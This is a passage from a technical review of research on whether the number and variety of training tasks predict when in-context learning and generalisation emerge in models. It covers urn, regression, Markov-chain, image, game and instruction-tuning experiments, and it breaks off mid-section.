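Cagnetta and Christensen calculate, without fitting any constants, when generalisation first appears. They restate the urn problem as text. Each topic is an urn with its own probability for each of K possible tokens. A document is a run of T tokens drawn independently from one topic. The training data are N documents drawn from D topics, and the model has to predict each token from those before it.

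The memorising solution requires the model to learn the probabilities of all K tokens in all D topics, or about DK numbers. In statistics, each number that a learner must estimate from data typically adds about 1/(2 × number of observations) to its average loss. With NT tokens to learn from, the excess loss is about

DK/(2NT)

The memorising solution starts to emerge when the number of tokens passes the number of quantities to learn, which happens at

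N_mem = DK/T

The information in the data sets this limit, so no training method can get around it. The limit is the point at which the data contain an average of K tokens per topic.

The generalising solution is the same add-one rule as before. After t tokens, of which c were of a particular type, it gives that type a probability of

(c + 1)/(t + K)

for the next token. This rule multiplies and adds counts, so a model can learn it by estimating a table of K² weights that convert counts into predictions. By the same statistical rule, the cost of estimating the table is about K²/(2NT). The number of topics does not appear in this expression, because the same table works for any topic.

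The model benefits from the table only once the improvement in its predictions exceeds this cost. Cagnetta and Christensen call the improvement G. It is the average amount by which the add-one rule reduces the loss, compared with giving every token the same probability:

G = ln K − (L₀ + L₁ + … + L_(T−1))/T

Here L_t is the average loss of the add-one rule after it has seen t tokens of a document from a new topic, and ln K is the loss from uniform guessing. Setting the cost equal to G gives

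N_gen = K²/(2TG)

The generalising solution comes first if N_gen is smaller than N_mem. Cancelling the common factors turns this into a condition on the number of topics:

D > K/(2G)

For a clear separation between the two stages, D has to be well above this value.

### A worked example

Suppose that there are 32 possible tokens, 512 topics and 128 tokens per document. The memorising solution then starts to emerge at

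N_mem = 512 × 32/128 = 128 documents

To find N_gen, one first needs G. Uniform guessing among 32 tokens has a loss of ln 32, or 3.466 nats (a nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits). A model that knew a document's topic exactly would have an average loss of 3.058, which is 0.407 lower. The add-one rule has to work out the topic from the document itself. Averaged over 128 tokens, this costs 0.175 nats per token, which leaves G = 0.232. The result is

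N_gen = 32²/(2 × 128 × 0.232) = 17.2 documents

The generalising solution appears at about 17 documents and begins to give way at about 128. The minimum number of topics is 32/(2G), which is about 69 when G is 0.232. Longer documents would raise G, but never above 0.407, so the minimum could not fall below about 39.

Changing the number of topics while keeping everything else fixed gives:

| Topics | Generalising solution emerges | Memorising solution emerges |
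|---|---|---|
| 32 | 17 documents | 8 documents |
| 64 | 17 documents | 16 documents |
| 512 | 17 documents | 128 documents |
| 4,096 | 17 documents | 1,024 documents |

These numbers mark where a change begins. At 128 documents, the model can have seen at most 128 of the 512 topics, so it cannot have memorised them all. By 1,280 documents, the formula gives a remaining excess loss of about 0.05 nats.

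Above the minimum of 69 topics, adding topics delays the point at which the model stops using the generalising solution, but does not make that solution appear sooner. If real abilities behaved this way, a forecaster would use the number of tasks only to check that it was high enough, and would have to predict the onset from the amount of data. The calculation in the first section, which assumes that an ability appears when a growing number of tasks reaches a threshold, would apply only if the number of tasks were the last condition to be met.

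Cagnetta and Christensen trained small transformers on this case. The losses on old and new topics fell together at first, but later the loss on new topics rose while the loss on old ones kept falling. They also varied K, D and T. When they plotted the loss on old topics against NT/(DK), the curves for different settings overlapped, and the loss approached its minimum at the predicted rate. The first improvement on new topics occurred at the same multiple of K²/(TG) regardless of the number of topics.

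With 64 possible tokens, a transformer trained on 32 topics did worse on new topics than uniform guessing, while one trained on 8,192 topics did about as well as the add-one rule.

This is the strongest evidence so far that someone could calculate a threshold from the data alone. But the experimenters chose the best network width, batch size, learning rate and training time for each data set, so that the model itself would not limit performance. To find the first improvement on new topics, they also picked the moment in each run when the model did best on those topics. A developer who stopped training at the lowest loss on familiar topics might get a different model. The estimate of N_gen also assumes that a transformer learns the add-one rule as if it were fitting a table of K² weights. Cagnetta and Christensen support this assumption with experiments but do not prove it.

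### Enough data is not enough training

Since the topic model and the urn problem are the same, one can compare this theory with the experiments of Wurgaft and colleagues. Their urns had 8 colours, and each sequence had 128 draws. With 256 urns, the formula gives

N_mem = 256 × 8/128 = 16 sequences

To observe the switch to memorising with 256 urns, Wurgaft and colleagues extended training to 2 million steps of 64 sequences each, or 128 million sequences in total.

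The two results are compatible. In Cagnetta and Christensen's experiments, N is the number of different documents, and the network can read each one many times. Wurgaft and colleagues used new sequences at every step and a network of fixed width. The formula gives the point at which the data contain enough information for memorising to begin, but a particular network may take far longer to start. Cagnetta and Christensen leave the course of training as an open problem. A forecaster who used N_mem to predict when memorising starts could therefore be wrong by a factor of millions.

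### What a forecaster would have to know

The three formulas predict different things and need different information:

| Theory | What it predicts | What one must know first |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | The minimum number of tasks | The number of dimensions the model works in, and that the training and test tasks have the same distribution |
| Wurgaft and colleagues | The training step at which generalisation is lost | Both solutions as programs, their losses on the training tasks, and three constants from earlier runs |
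| Cagnetta and Christensen | The amount of data at which each solution emerges | The number of topics, the number of possible tokens and the length of a document |

Only the formulas of Lu and colleagues and of Cagnetta and Christensen can be used before training begins. Both require knowing exactly how the data were generated. In ordinary text, the next word depends on the order of the words before it, a document can mix several topics, some topics are far more common than others, and the number of topics is unknown. Cagnetta and Christensen suggest that their methods could extend to sources in which token order matters, but they have not derived thresholds for such sources.

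The log-odds formula is also hard to apply to language because it requires the losses of both the memorising and the generalising solution. Researchers can calculate these for urns, where each solution takes only a few lines of code. But nobody can write down the generalising solution for an ability such as finding flaws in software, and doing so would already produce a program with that ability.

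The formulas would be easier to apply when developers generate training tasks with a program, because the developers could then count the tasks. They would still need to find what corresponds to the number of dimensions or the vocabulary size.

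## Does the threshold move with longer training or a larger model?

Task diversity can replace training compute as a predictor only if the threshold stays the same when training gets longer and models get larger. If the threshold were 16,000 tasks for a small model and 16 million for a large one, a forecaster who knew the number of tasks would also need to know the model's size, which is one of the main components of training compute.

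### The case for a fixed threshold

Raventós and colleagues argue that longer training doesn't move the threshold. It stayed the same when they doubled the number of steps or the number of prompts per step. They also compared runs with 128, 256 and 512 prompts per step, adjusting the number of steps so that every run used the same total number of prompts, and the models behaved identically.

The longest test used a smaller transformer, with 4 layers instead of 8 and half the width. Its threshold was between 2¹¹ (2,048) and 2¹² (4,096) tasks, and stayed there with eight times the original amount of data, which took 2 million training steps.

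The course of training also changed near the threshold. With few tasks, the small transformer first approached ridge regression (the generalising solution) and then turned away towards dMMSE (the memorising solution). The number of steps before the turn, t*, depended on the number of tasks, M:

t* ∝ M^0.47

Four times as many tasks therefore delayed the turn by a factor of about 1.9. This rule held up to 2¹⁰ tasks. With more tasks, the models were still approaching ridge when training ended, although the rule predicted that they would have turned by then. Above the threshold, their learning curves closely resembled that of a model with an unlimited supply of tasks. If models kept generalising only because training was short, one would expect the turn to keep following the rule.

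This is good evidence, but only over a limited range. An eightfold increase equals a little over two years of growth at the 2.5-fold annual rate in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The experimenters also lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, to zero by the end of each run, so a model that was about to change its behavior might have stopped learning before it did.

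### The objection

Wurgaft and colleagues reject the claim that, above the threshold, more training only brings a model closer to the generalising solution. They point out that Raventós and colleagues drew this conclusion from the distance to ridge alone. Their own measure uses the distance to both solutions:

relative distance = ½ × [1 + (d_G − d_M)/d_GM]

Here d_G and d_M are the distances from the transformer's predictions to those of the generalising and memorising solutions, and d_GM is the distance between the two solutions. The result is 0 if the transformer matches the generalising solution and 1 if it matches the memorising solution.

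A model can approach both solutions at once. If the solutions are 1 unit apart and a model starts 0.5 from the generalising one and 1.1 from the memorising one, its relative distance is 0.20. If more training reduces these distances to 0.4 and 0.9, the relative distance rises to 0.25, because the model has moved 0.2 closer to the memorising solution but only 0.1 closer to the generalising one.

Wurgaft and colleagues saw this pattern in regression with 256 and 512 tasks over 100,000 training steps. With 64 tasks, the distance to ridge shrank and then grew. They think the same reversal would probably happen at every number of tasks they examined, though it might take a very long time.

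Both sets of measurements can be right, since one concerns the distance to ridge and the other compares two distances. The two groups disagree about what would happen after much more training, which neither observed. The objection is also weakened by its task counts. 256 and 512 tasks are well below even the small transformer's threshold of about 2¹¹, and Raventós and colleagues agree that models below the threshold eventually memorise. The networks and noise levels differed, so the thresholds may not be comparable. Even so, Wurgaft and colleagues did not test regression with tens of thousands of tasks.

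Their own theory also allows a model to generalise indefinitely if the two solutions make almost identical predictions. The learning rate matters as well as training length. With a constant rate, some of their models stalled before memorising fully. Gradually lowering the rate brought them closer to the memorising solution, but a small change to the schedule could greatly reduce this effect.

The distance to ridge is the more useful measure for a forecaster because it shows how well the model handles new tasks. By that measure, the threshold did not move over the range tested.

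### How a model loses an ability

Below the threshold, training length clearly matters, because of transient generalisation. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, using images of 1,600 handwritten characters, each with a fixed label. A prompt showed eight labelled images followed by an unlabelled one. Three of the eight were of the same character as the unlabelled image, so the model could either copy the label from the prompt or remember it from training.

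To find out which it was doing, Singh and colleagues gave the characters new labels, chosen at random for each prompt, so that remembered labels were useless. Accuracy on this test rose, peaked and then declined, even though the training loss kept falling. They trained most of their models for 50 million steps, whereas an earlier study with the same settings had stopped after 500,000, before the peak. A forecaster who watched only the training loss would have expected accuracy to keep rising.

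More characters led to a higher peak and a slower decline. With the total fixed at 256,000 labelled images, 12,800 characters with 20 images each worked better than 1,600 characters with 160 images each. A moderate mix of common and rare characters also delayed the decline. Natural language has many different words, many of them rare, and Singh and colleagues suggest this may be why nobody had reported such a loss in large language models.

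### A race between memorising and generalising

There are two common explanations for why training on many tasks favours generalising. The first is that the network doesn't have the capacity to store them all. The second is that memorising takes longer when there are more tasks, so the network learns to generalise first.

Nguyen and Reddy (2024) tested these explanations on a one-layer transformer in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*. They created K random items, each with one of two labels. Each prompt contained 100 labelled items followed by a copy of one of them without its label. As in the image experiment, the network could look up the label in the prompt or remember it from training. The switch from remembering to looking up happened at K ≈ 10,000.

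In their simplified model of this network, the attention layer learns to look up labels while the layers after it memorise them. The two parts work separately and add their outputs. But each part learns only from the error that remains, so once one of them predicts well, the other has little left to learn from. The network therefore learns to look up labels only if

t_gen < t_mem

where t_gen is the time this takes to learn and t_mem is the time needed to memorise all the items. Nguyen and Reddy found that t_mem grew as K^0.7, while t_gen grew in proportion to the number of items in the prompt, N. Setting the two times equal gives the threshold:

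K* ∝ N^(1/0.7) ≈ N^1.43

In transformers trained with prompts of different lengths, the threshold grew as the prompt length to the power 1.41. Doubling the prompt length should therefore raise the threshold about 2.7-fold.

Capacity could not explain the threshold here, because the memorising part of the network had room for every measured set, from 500 to 50,000 items. By the same rule, doubling the speed of memorising would raise the threshold 2.7-fold, even with no added storage.

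Near the threshold, whether a network learned to look up labels depended on chance. Of about 250 networks trained from different random starting weights, some learned fairly early, others had not learned after 450,000 steps, and few fell in between. So even a forecaster who knew the threshold precisely might be able to predict only the probability that a particular training run would succeed.

The simplified model also explains how the ability can fade. Memorising slows greatly once the network can look up labels, but it continues. If weight decay acts strongly on the attention layer, that layer weakens as the memorised labels reduce the remaining error. Without weight decay there, the ability lasts. This agrees with the image experiments, in which weight decay on the attention layers alone did not prevent the ability from fading, while weight decay on the layers thought to store memorised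 labels reduced the fading.

### One threshold for appearing and another for lasting

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) presents evidence that speed and capacity set different thresholds. The tasks were Markov chains, which generate sequences in which the probability of each state depends only on the state before it. Each chain had ten states and its own table of probabilities for moving between them. The researchers drew K chains at random, trained a two-layer transformer to predict the next state in sequences from those chains, and tested it on new ones.

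The transformer could use four strategies. Two generalise by counting either single states or pairs of consecutive states. In the sequence A B A C A B A, a model that counts single states would predict A next, because A makes up four of the seven states. A model that counts pairs would predict B, because the earlier As were followed by B twice and C once. Counting pairs is the best strategy for a new chain, because it captures how each state depends on the previous one. The other two strategies memorise the training chains, use either single states or pairs to identify which chain produced the sequence, and then apply its stored probabilities.

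Each strategy corresponds to a phase, which is a range of training times and numbers of chains in which the model behaves that way. Nearly all the models began by counting single states. What happened next depended on the number of chains:

| Number of training chains | What follows the counting of single states |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | Memorising, at first from single states and later from pairs |
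| From about 94 to about 7,000 | A sudden switch to counting pairs, then a gradual change to memorising |
| Above about 7,000 | A sudden switch to counting pairs, which appears to be permanent |

The experimenters also traced how the network implemented these strategies. It counted pairs using an induction head, two attention layers that together find earlier occurrences of the current state and read off what came next. It memorised from pairs by averaging information from the whole sequence into a single vector that identified the chain. When the experimenters replaced this vector with one from another sequence, the network's predictions followed that sequence's chain.

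A race between memorising the chains and learning the induction head sets the lower threshold, at about 94 chains. Reducing one of the induction head's training signals to a tenth slowed its learning and roughly doubled the threshold. The network's structure stayed the same, so a lack of capacity could not have caused the increase. In a separate test, telling the network which chain each sequence came from sped up memorising and raised the threshold about tenfold. Above the lower threshold, adding chains did not make the induction head form any sooner.

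The upper threshold is less certain because the experimenters had to extrapolate it. They measured the time, Δτ, from when a model began counting pairs to when its training loss became too low to achieve without memorising. It grew as

Δτ ∝ (K₂ − K)^−2

where K₂, the upper threshold, came out at about 7,000. Going from 3,500 chains to 5,250 halves the distance to 7,000, so it makes the wait about four times as long. At 7,000 the formula gives an infinite wait.

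Gibson and colleagues checked this by counting how many chains each model eventually memorised. When trained on more than about 256 chains, models memorised only some of them, and the fraction fell steadily as the number of chains grew. Extending this trend to zero gives about 5,000 chains. The two estimates are reasonably close, which supports the idea that a model trained on more chains than the upper threshold cannot store them well enough to benefit from them.

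This account helps to settle the dispute about regression. Raventós and colleagues looked for the point beyond which more training no longer pushes a model towards memorising, which corresponds to the upper threshold. The slow memorisation that Wurgaft and colleagues saw would be expected between the two thresholds. But this is only an analogy, because nobody has traced the same two mechanisms in the regression networks.

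*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* raises a further complication.

In that experiment, published in 2026, adding tasks stopped a model from memorising only when it also reduced the data for each task. When every added task kept the same share of the training data, the model kept memorising at every number of tasks tested, up to eight. The experiment used very few tasks, but its results suggest that some apparent thresholds in the number of tasks are really thresholds in the amount of data per task.

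### Model size and weight decay

If limited capacity sets the upper threshold, a larger model should have a higher one. Gibson and colleagues tested this with a simplified version of the memorising network. The threshold rose roughly exponentially with the length of the vector that identifies the chain, up to a length of about 100 numbers, which is enough to hold a chain's whole table. Removing one layer from the part that turns this vector into a prediction lowered the threshold tenfold.

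The regression experiments gave a similar result. The small transformer crossed its threshold at 2¹¹ to 2¹² tasks and the larger one at 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁵, about eight times as many. The larger model has twice the layers and twice the width, and so about eight times as many weights, which means the threshold rose roughly in proportion to size between these two models. Making the small model wider or deeper also raised its threshold, but making the larger one wider had no visible effect.

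Wurgaft and colleagues also found that networks with wider internal layers memorised more. In their formula, the penalty on complex solutions shrank as width increased, which favours memorising. Similarly, in the work on task vectors, the number of tasks at which networks shifted away from memorising rose from about 5 to 8.6 as width increased from 32 to 512, with most of the rise at the smaller widths.

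The image experiments are an exception. There, wider models reached a higher peak on the relabelled test and lost the ability more slowly, while depth had no consistent effect. Singh and colleagues suggest that memorising and generalising compete for space inside the network, and that a wider network has more room for both.

In regression, the threshold rises with model size but falls with weight decay. Raventós and colleagues increased weight decay over three orders of magnitude, and the threshold fell each time. But with more weight decay, the models above the threshold also matched ridge regression less closely, so a lower threshold did not mean better performance. The small transformer likewise crossed its threshold with fewer tasks than the larger one but was less accurate overall.

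### What a moving threshold does to a forecast

A larger model may therefore need more task diversity before its generalisation lasts. It is less clear whether it also needs more diversity to generalise at all. That depends on whether extra size speeds up memorising more than generalising, and Gibson and colleagues did not measure the lower threshold across a range of model sizes.

The arithmetic in the first section assumed a fixed threshold. If the number of training tasks, M, doubles every d years and the threshold, K, doubles every g years because models are growing, the time left becomes

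t = log₂(K/M) / (1/d − 1/g)

In the earlier example, the number of tasks doubled every year and a threshold of 100,000 was three years away. If the threshold also doubled every two years, the wait would be six years. If it doubled every year, the number of tasks would never catch up. So a forecaster would need to know how fast developers are adding tasks, how fast models are growing, and how much that growth moves the threshold.

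## Do similar thresholds appear in meta-learning on images and in games?

In the regression, urn and Markov-chain experiments, a task is a short list of numbers. Tasks based on images and video games are richer, and researchers were varying the number of these tasks as early as 2018, before the regression results appeared. Some found an abrupt change and others a gradual improvement. In one set of experiments, when there were too many tasks, the model could not learn any of them in the time allowed.

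### Scrambled images

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, made many tasks from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. For each task, they scrambled the images with a random projection, which replaces every pixel with a random weighted sum of all the pixels. They also shuffled the ten labels, so every 7 might be labelled 2. A scrambled digit looks like noise, but two 7s scrambled the same way still resemble each other. A transformer received a sequence of 100 images from one task and had to label each one, using the labelled images before it as examples.

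The experiments tested whether a model was learning from the examples by comparing its accuracy on the last image with its accuracy on the first. The transformers passed through three phases as the number of training tasks rose. With few tasks, they labelled images from the training tasks correctly straight away, so further examples made no difference. With more tasks, they needed the examples to identify the training task, so their accuracy improved along the sequence, but only on tasks from training. With even more tasks, it also improved on new ones. The middle phase resembles the memorising solution in the regression experiments.

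A transformer learned new tasks only if it was large enough and had been trained on at least 2¹³ (8,192) tasks. An ordinary classifier given one image at a time could fit a number of tasks roughly proportional to its size, but it never handled new ones.

On MNIST the last transition was abrupt. Kirsch and colleagues trained a small transformer 32 times at each of several task counts near the boundary, and almost every run ended up clearly memorising or clearly generalising. Some runs began to generalise at about 6,000 tasks, and with more tasks all of them did. Nguyen and Reddy later found a similar split between runs in their label look-up experiment. But when the tasks came from Fashion-MNIST, a set of pictures of clothing, the loss on new tasks changed much more smoothly. So whether a jump appears can depend on the images, even with the same method.

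The ability also carried over to other kinds of images. After training on 2²⁵ (about 34 million) MNIST tasks, a transformer did as well on Fashion-MNIST as one trained on Fashion-MNIST itself, although transfer in the other direction was weaker. Given 99 labelled Fashion-MNIST images, a transformer trained on MNIST tasks labelled the hundredth correctly 62% of the time. A classifier trained on the same examples by gradient descent, the standard way to adjust a network's weights, was right 51% of the time. On CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs, the transformer scored only 19% and gradient descent 15%, where guessing would give 10%. Ninety-nine examples were probably too few for either method.

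Kirsch and colleagues compared several types of network and found that performance depended more on the size of a network's working memory than on its number of weights. Working memory here means how much information from earlier examples a network can carry forward to its next prediction. Transformers have an unusually large working memory for their number of weights. A forecast that adjusts the threshold for model size, as the previous section suggested, might therefore need to measure size differently for different types of network.

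### When more tasks delay learning

Models trained on many scrambled tasks often made almost no progress at first. In one run on 2¹⁶ (65,536) Fashion-MNIST tasks, the loss barely moved for about 35,000 steps and then dropped sharply. During this plateau, the model memorised small biases in the training data, and its loss on new tasks rose. A forecaster could not have told from the training loss or from a test on new tasks that the ability was about to appear.

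Adding tasks made the plateau longer, while increasing the batch size, the number of tasks the model processes in each step, made it shorter. Kirsch and colleagues mapped the outcome after 50,000 steps for different combinations of task count and batch size. With too few tasks, the model memorised. With enough tasks and a large enough batch, it generalised. With too many tasks for the batch size, it was still on the plateau when training ended, although it might have left the plateau with longer training.

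In this experiment, a forecaster would need to know both the number of tasks and the compute. A developer could pass the required number of tasks and still see no new ability because the training budget had not grown to match. Larger batches reduced the number of steps a model spent on the plateau, but they increased the total number of tasks it processed before leaving, so they used more compute.

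Kirsch and colleagues removed the plateau by making the data less varied, using the same label order for a fraction of each batch. The model then went smoothly from memorising to learning new tasks. They suspect that ordinary language also contains easy patterns that a model can memorise first.

### Mixing different kinds of task

Kim, Kwon and colleagues seem to have found the opposite in *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau* (2024). They trained transformers on up to six kinds of problem, four of them types of regression and two of them sparse parity problems. In a sparse parity problem, each input is a list of ten numbers, each 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of two or three of them. The model must infer from the examples which positions determine the answer.

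Trained on sparse parity alone, a transformer was still on the plateau after a million steps. Adding other kinds of problem freed it quickly, as these average numbers of steps show:

| Kinds of problem in training | Linear regression | Sparse parity, two positions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35,600 | More than 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 13,800 | 26,500 |
| 3 | 4,800 | 6,600 |
| 6 | 1,900 | 2,300 |

The number of prompts per step stayed the same, so only a sixth of the prompts in the mixture of six were linear regression. The transformer therefore left the plateau after about one hundredth as many linear regression prompts as it needed when it trained on linear regression alone. It also learned all six kinds together in fewer steps than it needed to learn the easiest one alone.

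Kirsch and colleagues added more tasks of one kind, each a new scrambling of the same images. Kim and colleagues added new kinds of task, and within each kind they drew a new function for every prompt, even when they trained on that kind alone. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* varied a third quantity, the spread of tasks. A forecaster who combined all of these into one number could not tell whether an increase would make an ability appear earlier or later.

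Kim and colleagues think that different kinds of problem share a common structure, that learning this structure causes the plateau, and that seeing it in several forms makes it easier to learn. To test this, they trained a model on one kind of problem until it left the plateau and then switched it to another. The second plateau was usually much shorter. Models that had first learned a look-up task gained little, so the shared structure is more than an induction head, the look-up mechanism described in the previous section. Kim and colleagues could not say what else the structure contains.

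Later work supports this account. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* found that a simplified model first learns what its tasks have in common, then learns their differences much faster. GPT-2, an early language model design, showed a similar benefit from diversity. One exception is Regbench, a set of problems based on randomly generated formal languages. When Kim and colleagues added it, the plateau became shorter for the other problems but not for Regbench.

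Adding regression problems to the training tasks made sparse parity easy to learn, with no extra sparse parity data, although it had previously seemed unlearnable. A forecaster who counted only the tasks that resembled sparse parity would have missed the cause.

### Rare characters and bursts

Both of these groups built tasks that a model could solve only by using the prompt or by storing many tasks. In ordinary text, by contrast, most words keep roughly the same meaning from one page to the next. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) asked why a model trained on ordinary text would learn from its prompt at all. They used images of handwritten characters with fixed labels, in the set-up that Singh and colleagues later ran for much longer. They counted classes, each of which is one character with its label.

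Increasing the number of classes from 100 to 1,600 improved in-context learning on characters that the model had never seen. Chan and colleagues then rotated and flipped the images to create 12,800 classes, and performance improved again. Some characters look the same after a rotation or a flip, so one image could have had several labels. This may have contributed to the second gain, because in a separate experiment, giving each character several labels also encouraged in-context learning.

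The training data needed bursts as well as enough classes. In a burst, the same character appears several times in one sequence. In the experiments on the number of classes, 90% of the sequences were bursty. Text is bursty too, since a rare name that appears once on a page is likely to appear there again. Two data sets with the same characters in the same proportions could therefore produce different abilities if the characters were ordered differently, and counting tasks or classes would not reveal the difference.

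Better in-context learning usually came with worse memory for the training characters. The exception occurred when a few characters were very common and most were rare. Chan and colleagues made the frequency of a character proportional to

1/r^α

where r is its rank, with 1 for the most common. With α = 0, all 12,800 characters were equally common, and the model learned from the prompt but memorised none of them. Large values of α had the opposite effect. At α = 1, which is close to the value for words in many languages, the model did well at both, although it memorised only the common characters.

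Recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time, never learned from the prompt in these experiments. Chan and colleagues gave them as many weights as the transformer, but the results on scrambled images suggest that their smaller working memory may have limited them.

In longer runs, Singh and colleagues confirmed that more characters and a moderate skew in frequency helped. They also confirmed that the ability could fade, which Chan and colleagues had noticed in some of their shorter runs.

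### Levels in video games

The earliest of these experiments used reinforcement learning. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built a game called CoinRun, in which a character has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so the experimenters could choose exactly how many an agent trained on. Each level counts as one task. They trained agents on between 100 and 16,000 levels, and others on an unlimited supply, for the same number of steps. They then measured the percentage of new levels that the agents solved:

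| Training levels | Basic network | Deeper network |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67% | 67% |
| 500 | 71% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 73% | 85% |
| 2,000 | 76% | 91% |
| 4,000 | 78% | 96% |
| 8,000 | 84% | 97% |
| 16,000 | 88% | 98% |
| Unlimited | 90% | 98% |

The scores rise steadily across this range without a jump, and for the deeper network they flatten above 4,000 levels. A jump could have occurred below 100 levels, but probably not a large one. In a later version of the game, an agent that could not see the screen earned about half of the maximum reward, so 67% may be only modestly better than playing blind.

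These results support the weak claim, since training time was the same for every agent, but they give forecasters no usable threshold. Any cut-off would be arbitrary and depend on the network. The deeper network solved 80% of new levels after training on 500 levels, while the basic one needed between 4,000 and 8,000. In the regression experiments, larger models needed more tasks, but the threshold there was not based on a fixed score.

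The number of training levels needed also varied between games. In a maze game, agents needed more than 32,000 levels to solve 95% of new mazes, at least eight times as many as the deeper network needed for the same score in CoinRun. Both games use simple controls and small images, and it is not obvious how to predict the difference without running the experiment.

The same team repeated the test on Procgen, a collection of 16 games that includes a new version of CoinRun (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019, *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*). They trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of each game. When the training set was small, agents did much better on their training levels than on new ones, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. The team recommended 500 levels for routine tests, which they described as near the region where generalisation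 begins. This is a rough guide for the whole collection, not a measured threshold for each game.

In many of the Procgen games, scores on the training levels also began to rise once the number of levels passed a certain point. This is unusual, because a larger training set is normally harder to fit. The team attributes the rise to easy levels teaching skills that help with hard ones. A harder version of CoinRun had already shown the same pattern, with the average training score falling from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rising to 15.2 with about 410,000.

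This turn came too late to serve as a warning, though forecasters could see it in the training scores without held-out tasks. At 1,600 levels, where the training score was lowest, the score on new levels had already risen from 2.2 to 8.9, more than half of its eventual maximum of about 16.

*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found similar gradual gains when it repeated the test with agents that plan ahead. Both its main agents and its baseline improved consistently on new tasks as the number of training tasks rose.

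### Billions of possible tasks

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) moved from levels of one game to many different games. Its environment, XLand, generates three-dimensional worlds and gives each player a goal, such as holding a purple sphere or staying out of an opponent's sight. A task combines a world, a set of goals and the behaviour of any other players. According to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), each agent in the final generation played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds, for a total of 3.4 million different tasks.

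These agents earned at least some reward on every held-out task that a human could solve. They could also play versions of hide and seek and capture the flag, neither of which was in their training. This is evidence that varied training can produce broad abilities, but there was no comparison across different numbers of tasks, so it doesn't show how many the agents needed. The choice of tasks also mattered. During training, a filter removed tasks that were too easy or too hard for the agent at that point. When Stooke and colleagues turned the filter off, performance on the agents' weaker tasks fell by about 65%.

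AdA, the successor to these agents, could improve over repeated attempts at a new task without changing its weights. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, compares agents trained on pools of 200 million and 25 billion tasks. The larger pool gave better results on new tasks, especially for the larger of two models. This fits the finding that larger models memorise more readily, but two pool sizes are too few to show whether performance jumped or rose steadily between them.

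The size of the pool also overstates how many tasks an agent experienced. The main single-agent version of AdA trained for 100 billion steps, and each attempt at a task took at least 75 steps, so it had time for at most 1.3 billion attempts. It therefore cannot have tried more than about 5% of the 25 billion tasks in the pool. A forecaster who measured task diversity by the size of the pool would have overestimated the number of tasks in training at least 19-fold, an error of more than four doublings in the earlier arithmetic.

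## Does instruction tuning show a threshold in the number of tasks?

Instruction tuning is closer to commercial practice than regression or video games are. Here a task is a written instruction, such as "summarise this article", along with the inputs it applies to. An experiment with artificial instructions found a sharp threshold at a few hundred tasks. Studies of real instructions have mostly found gradual improvement, although one of them contains a jump that is smoothed out in the average.

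### Rewriting strings

In *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) used rules as instructions, each telling the model to replace one string of letters with another. For example, the rule aa → bac turns caaba into cbacba. A list of such rules, applied in order, can in principle carry out any computation.

The researchers trained small transformers from scratch, each on one million examples, and varied the number of rules those examples covered. 100 rules would mean 10,000 examples of each, and 100,000 rules would mean 10. Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never generalised to new ones, models trained on 1,000 or more always did, and accuracy on new rules jumped at around 400.

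Every model had the same amount of data, so this is good evidence for the weak claim. The strong claim requires a sharp jump. Memorising can't explain the result, because most of the experiments used patterns of 20 letters. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ strings of that length, so a thousand rules cover almost none of them.

The jump may partly reflect the scoring. If an answer counts only when the whole string is right, small improvements on each letter can raise the score a lot. For a 50-letter string, raising accuracy per letter from 95% to 99.9% raises accuracy on the whole string from 8% to 95%. Accuracy per letter might therefore rise more smoothly. The models were all the same size, so the experiment doesn't show whether a larger one would need more than 400 rules.

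### Narrow rules and uneven frequencies

In another test, Zhang and colleagues limited the rules to strings with a regular pattern: repeated letters (aaabbbccc), repeated blocks (abcabc) or mirrored blocks (abccbaabc). Models trained on just one of these patterns could apply new rules that were equally regular, but their accuracy on less regular strings was zero. Combining repeated letters with repeated blocks didn't help, but models trained on all three patterns could apply rules with no pattern at all.

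This took more rules than before. Models trained on 500 rules still failed, while those trained on 5,000 reached high accuracy. The strings were also longer in this test, which may explain some of the difference. As in the regression experiments with caps on a sphere, success depended on both the number of tasks and their spread.

Models also needed fewer training rules when the inputs were more varied. *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation* (2024), an expanded version of the study by the same researchers, tested models on inputs that contained the target string between 1 and 20 times. Models trained on 500 rules scored 0% if the target had always occurred once in training, and 62% if it had occurred anywhere from 1 to 20 times. With 200 rules, both groups scored 0%.

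Real data sets contain some instructions far more often than others, so Zhang and colleagues also made some rules much more common. This hardly affected models trained on 10,000 rules or more, but with 1,000 rules, accuracy fell steeply once the imbalance was large enough. They argue that the rarer rules then had almost no effect, leaving fewer than 500 effective ones. That can't be the whole explanation, because models trained on 100,000 rules generalised with an average of only ten examples per rule. Perhaps a few very common rules made memorising more worthwhile. A forecaster who looked only at the number of rules would have wrongly expected the models with 1,000 rules and a large imbalance to generalise.

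### When the model is already trained

Most pre-trained models can already do plain string replacement, so it is a poor test for them. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion weights, a harder task. The model had to replace a word in a sentence and encrypt the new word by shifting each letter a given number of places in the alphabet. In 40% of cases, the word to be replaced was missing, and the model only had to copy the sentence.

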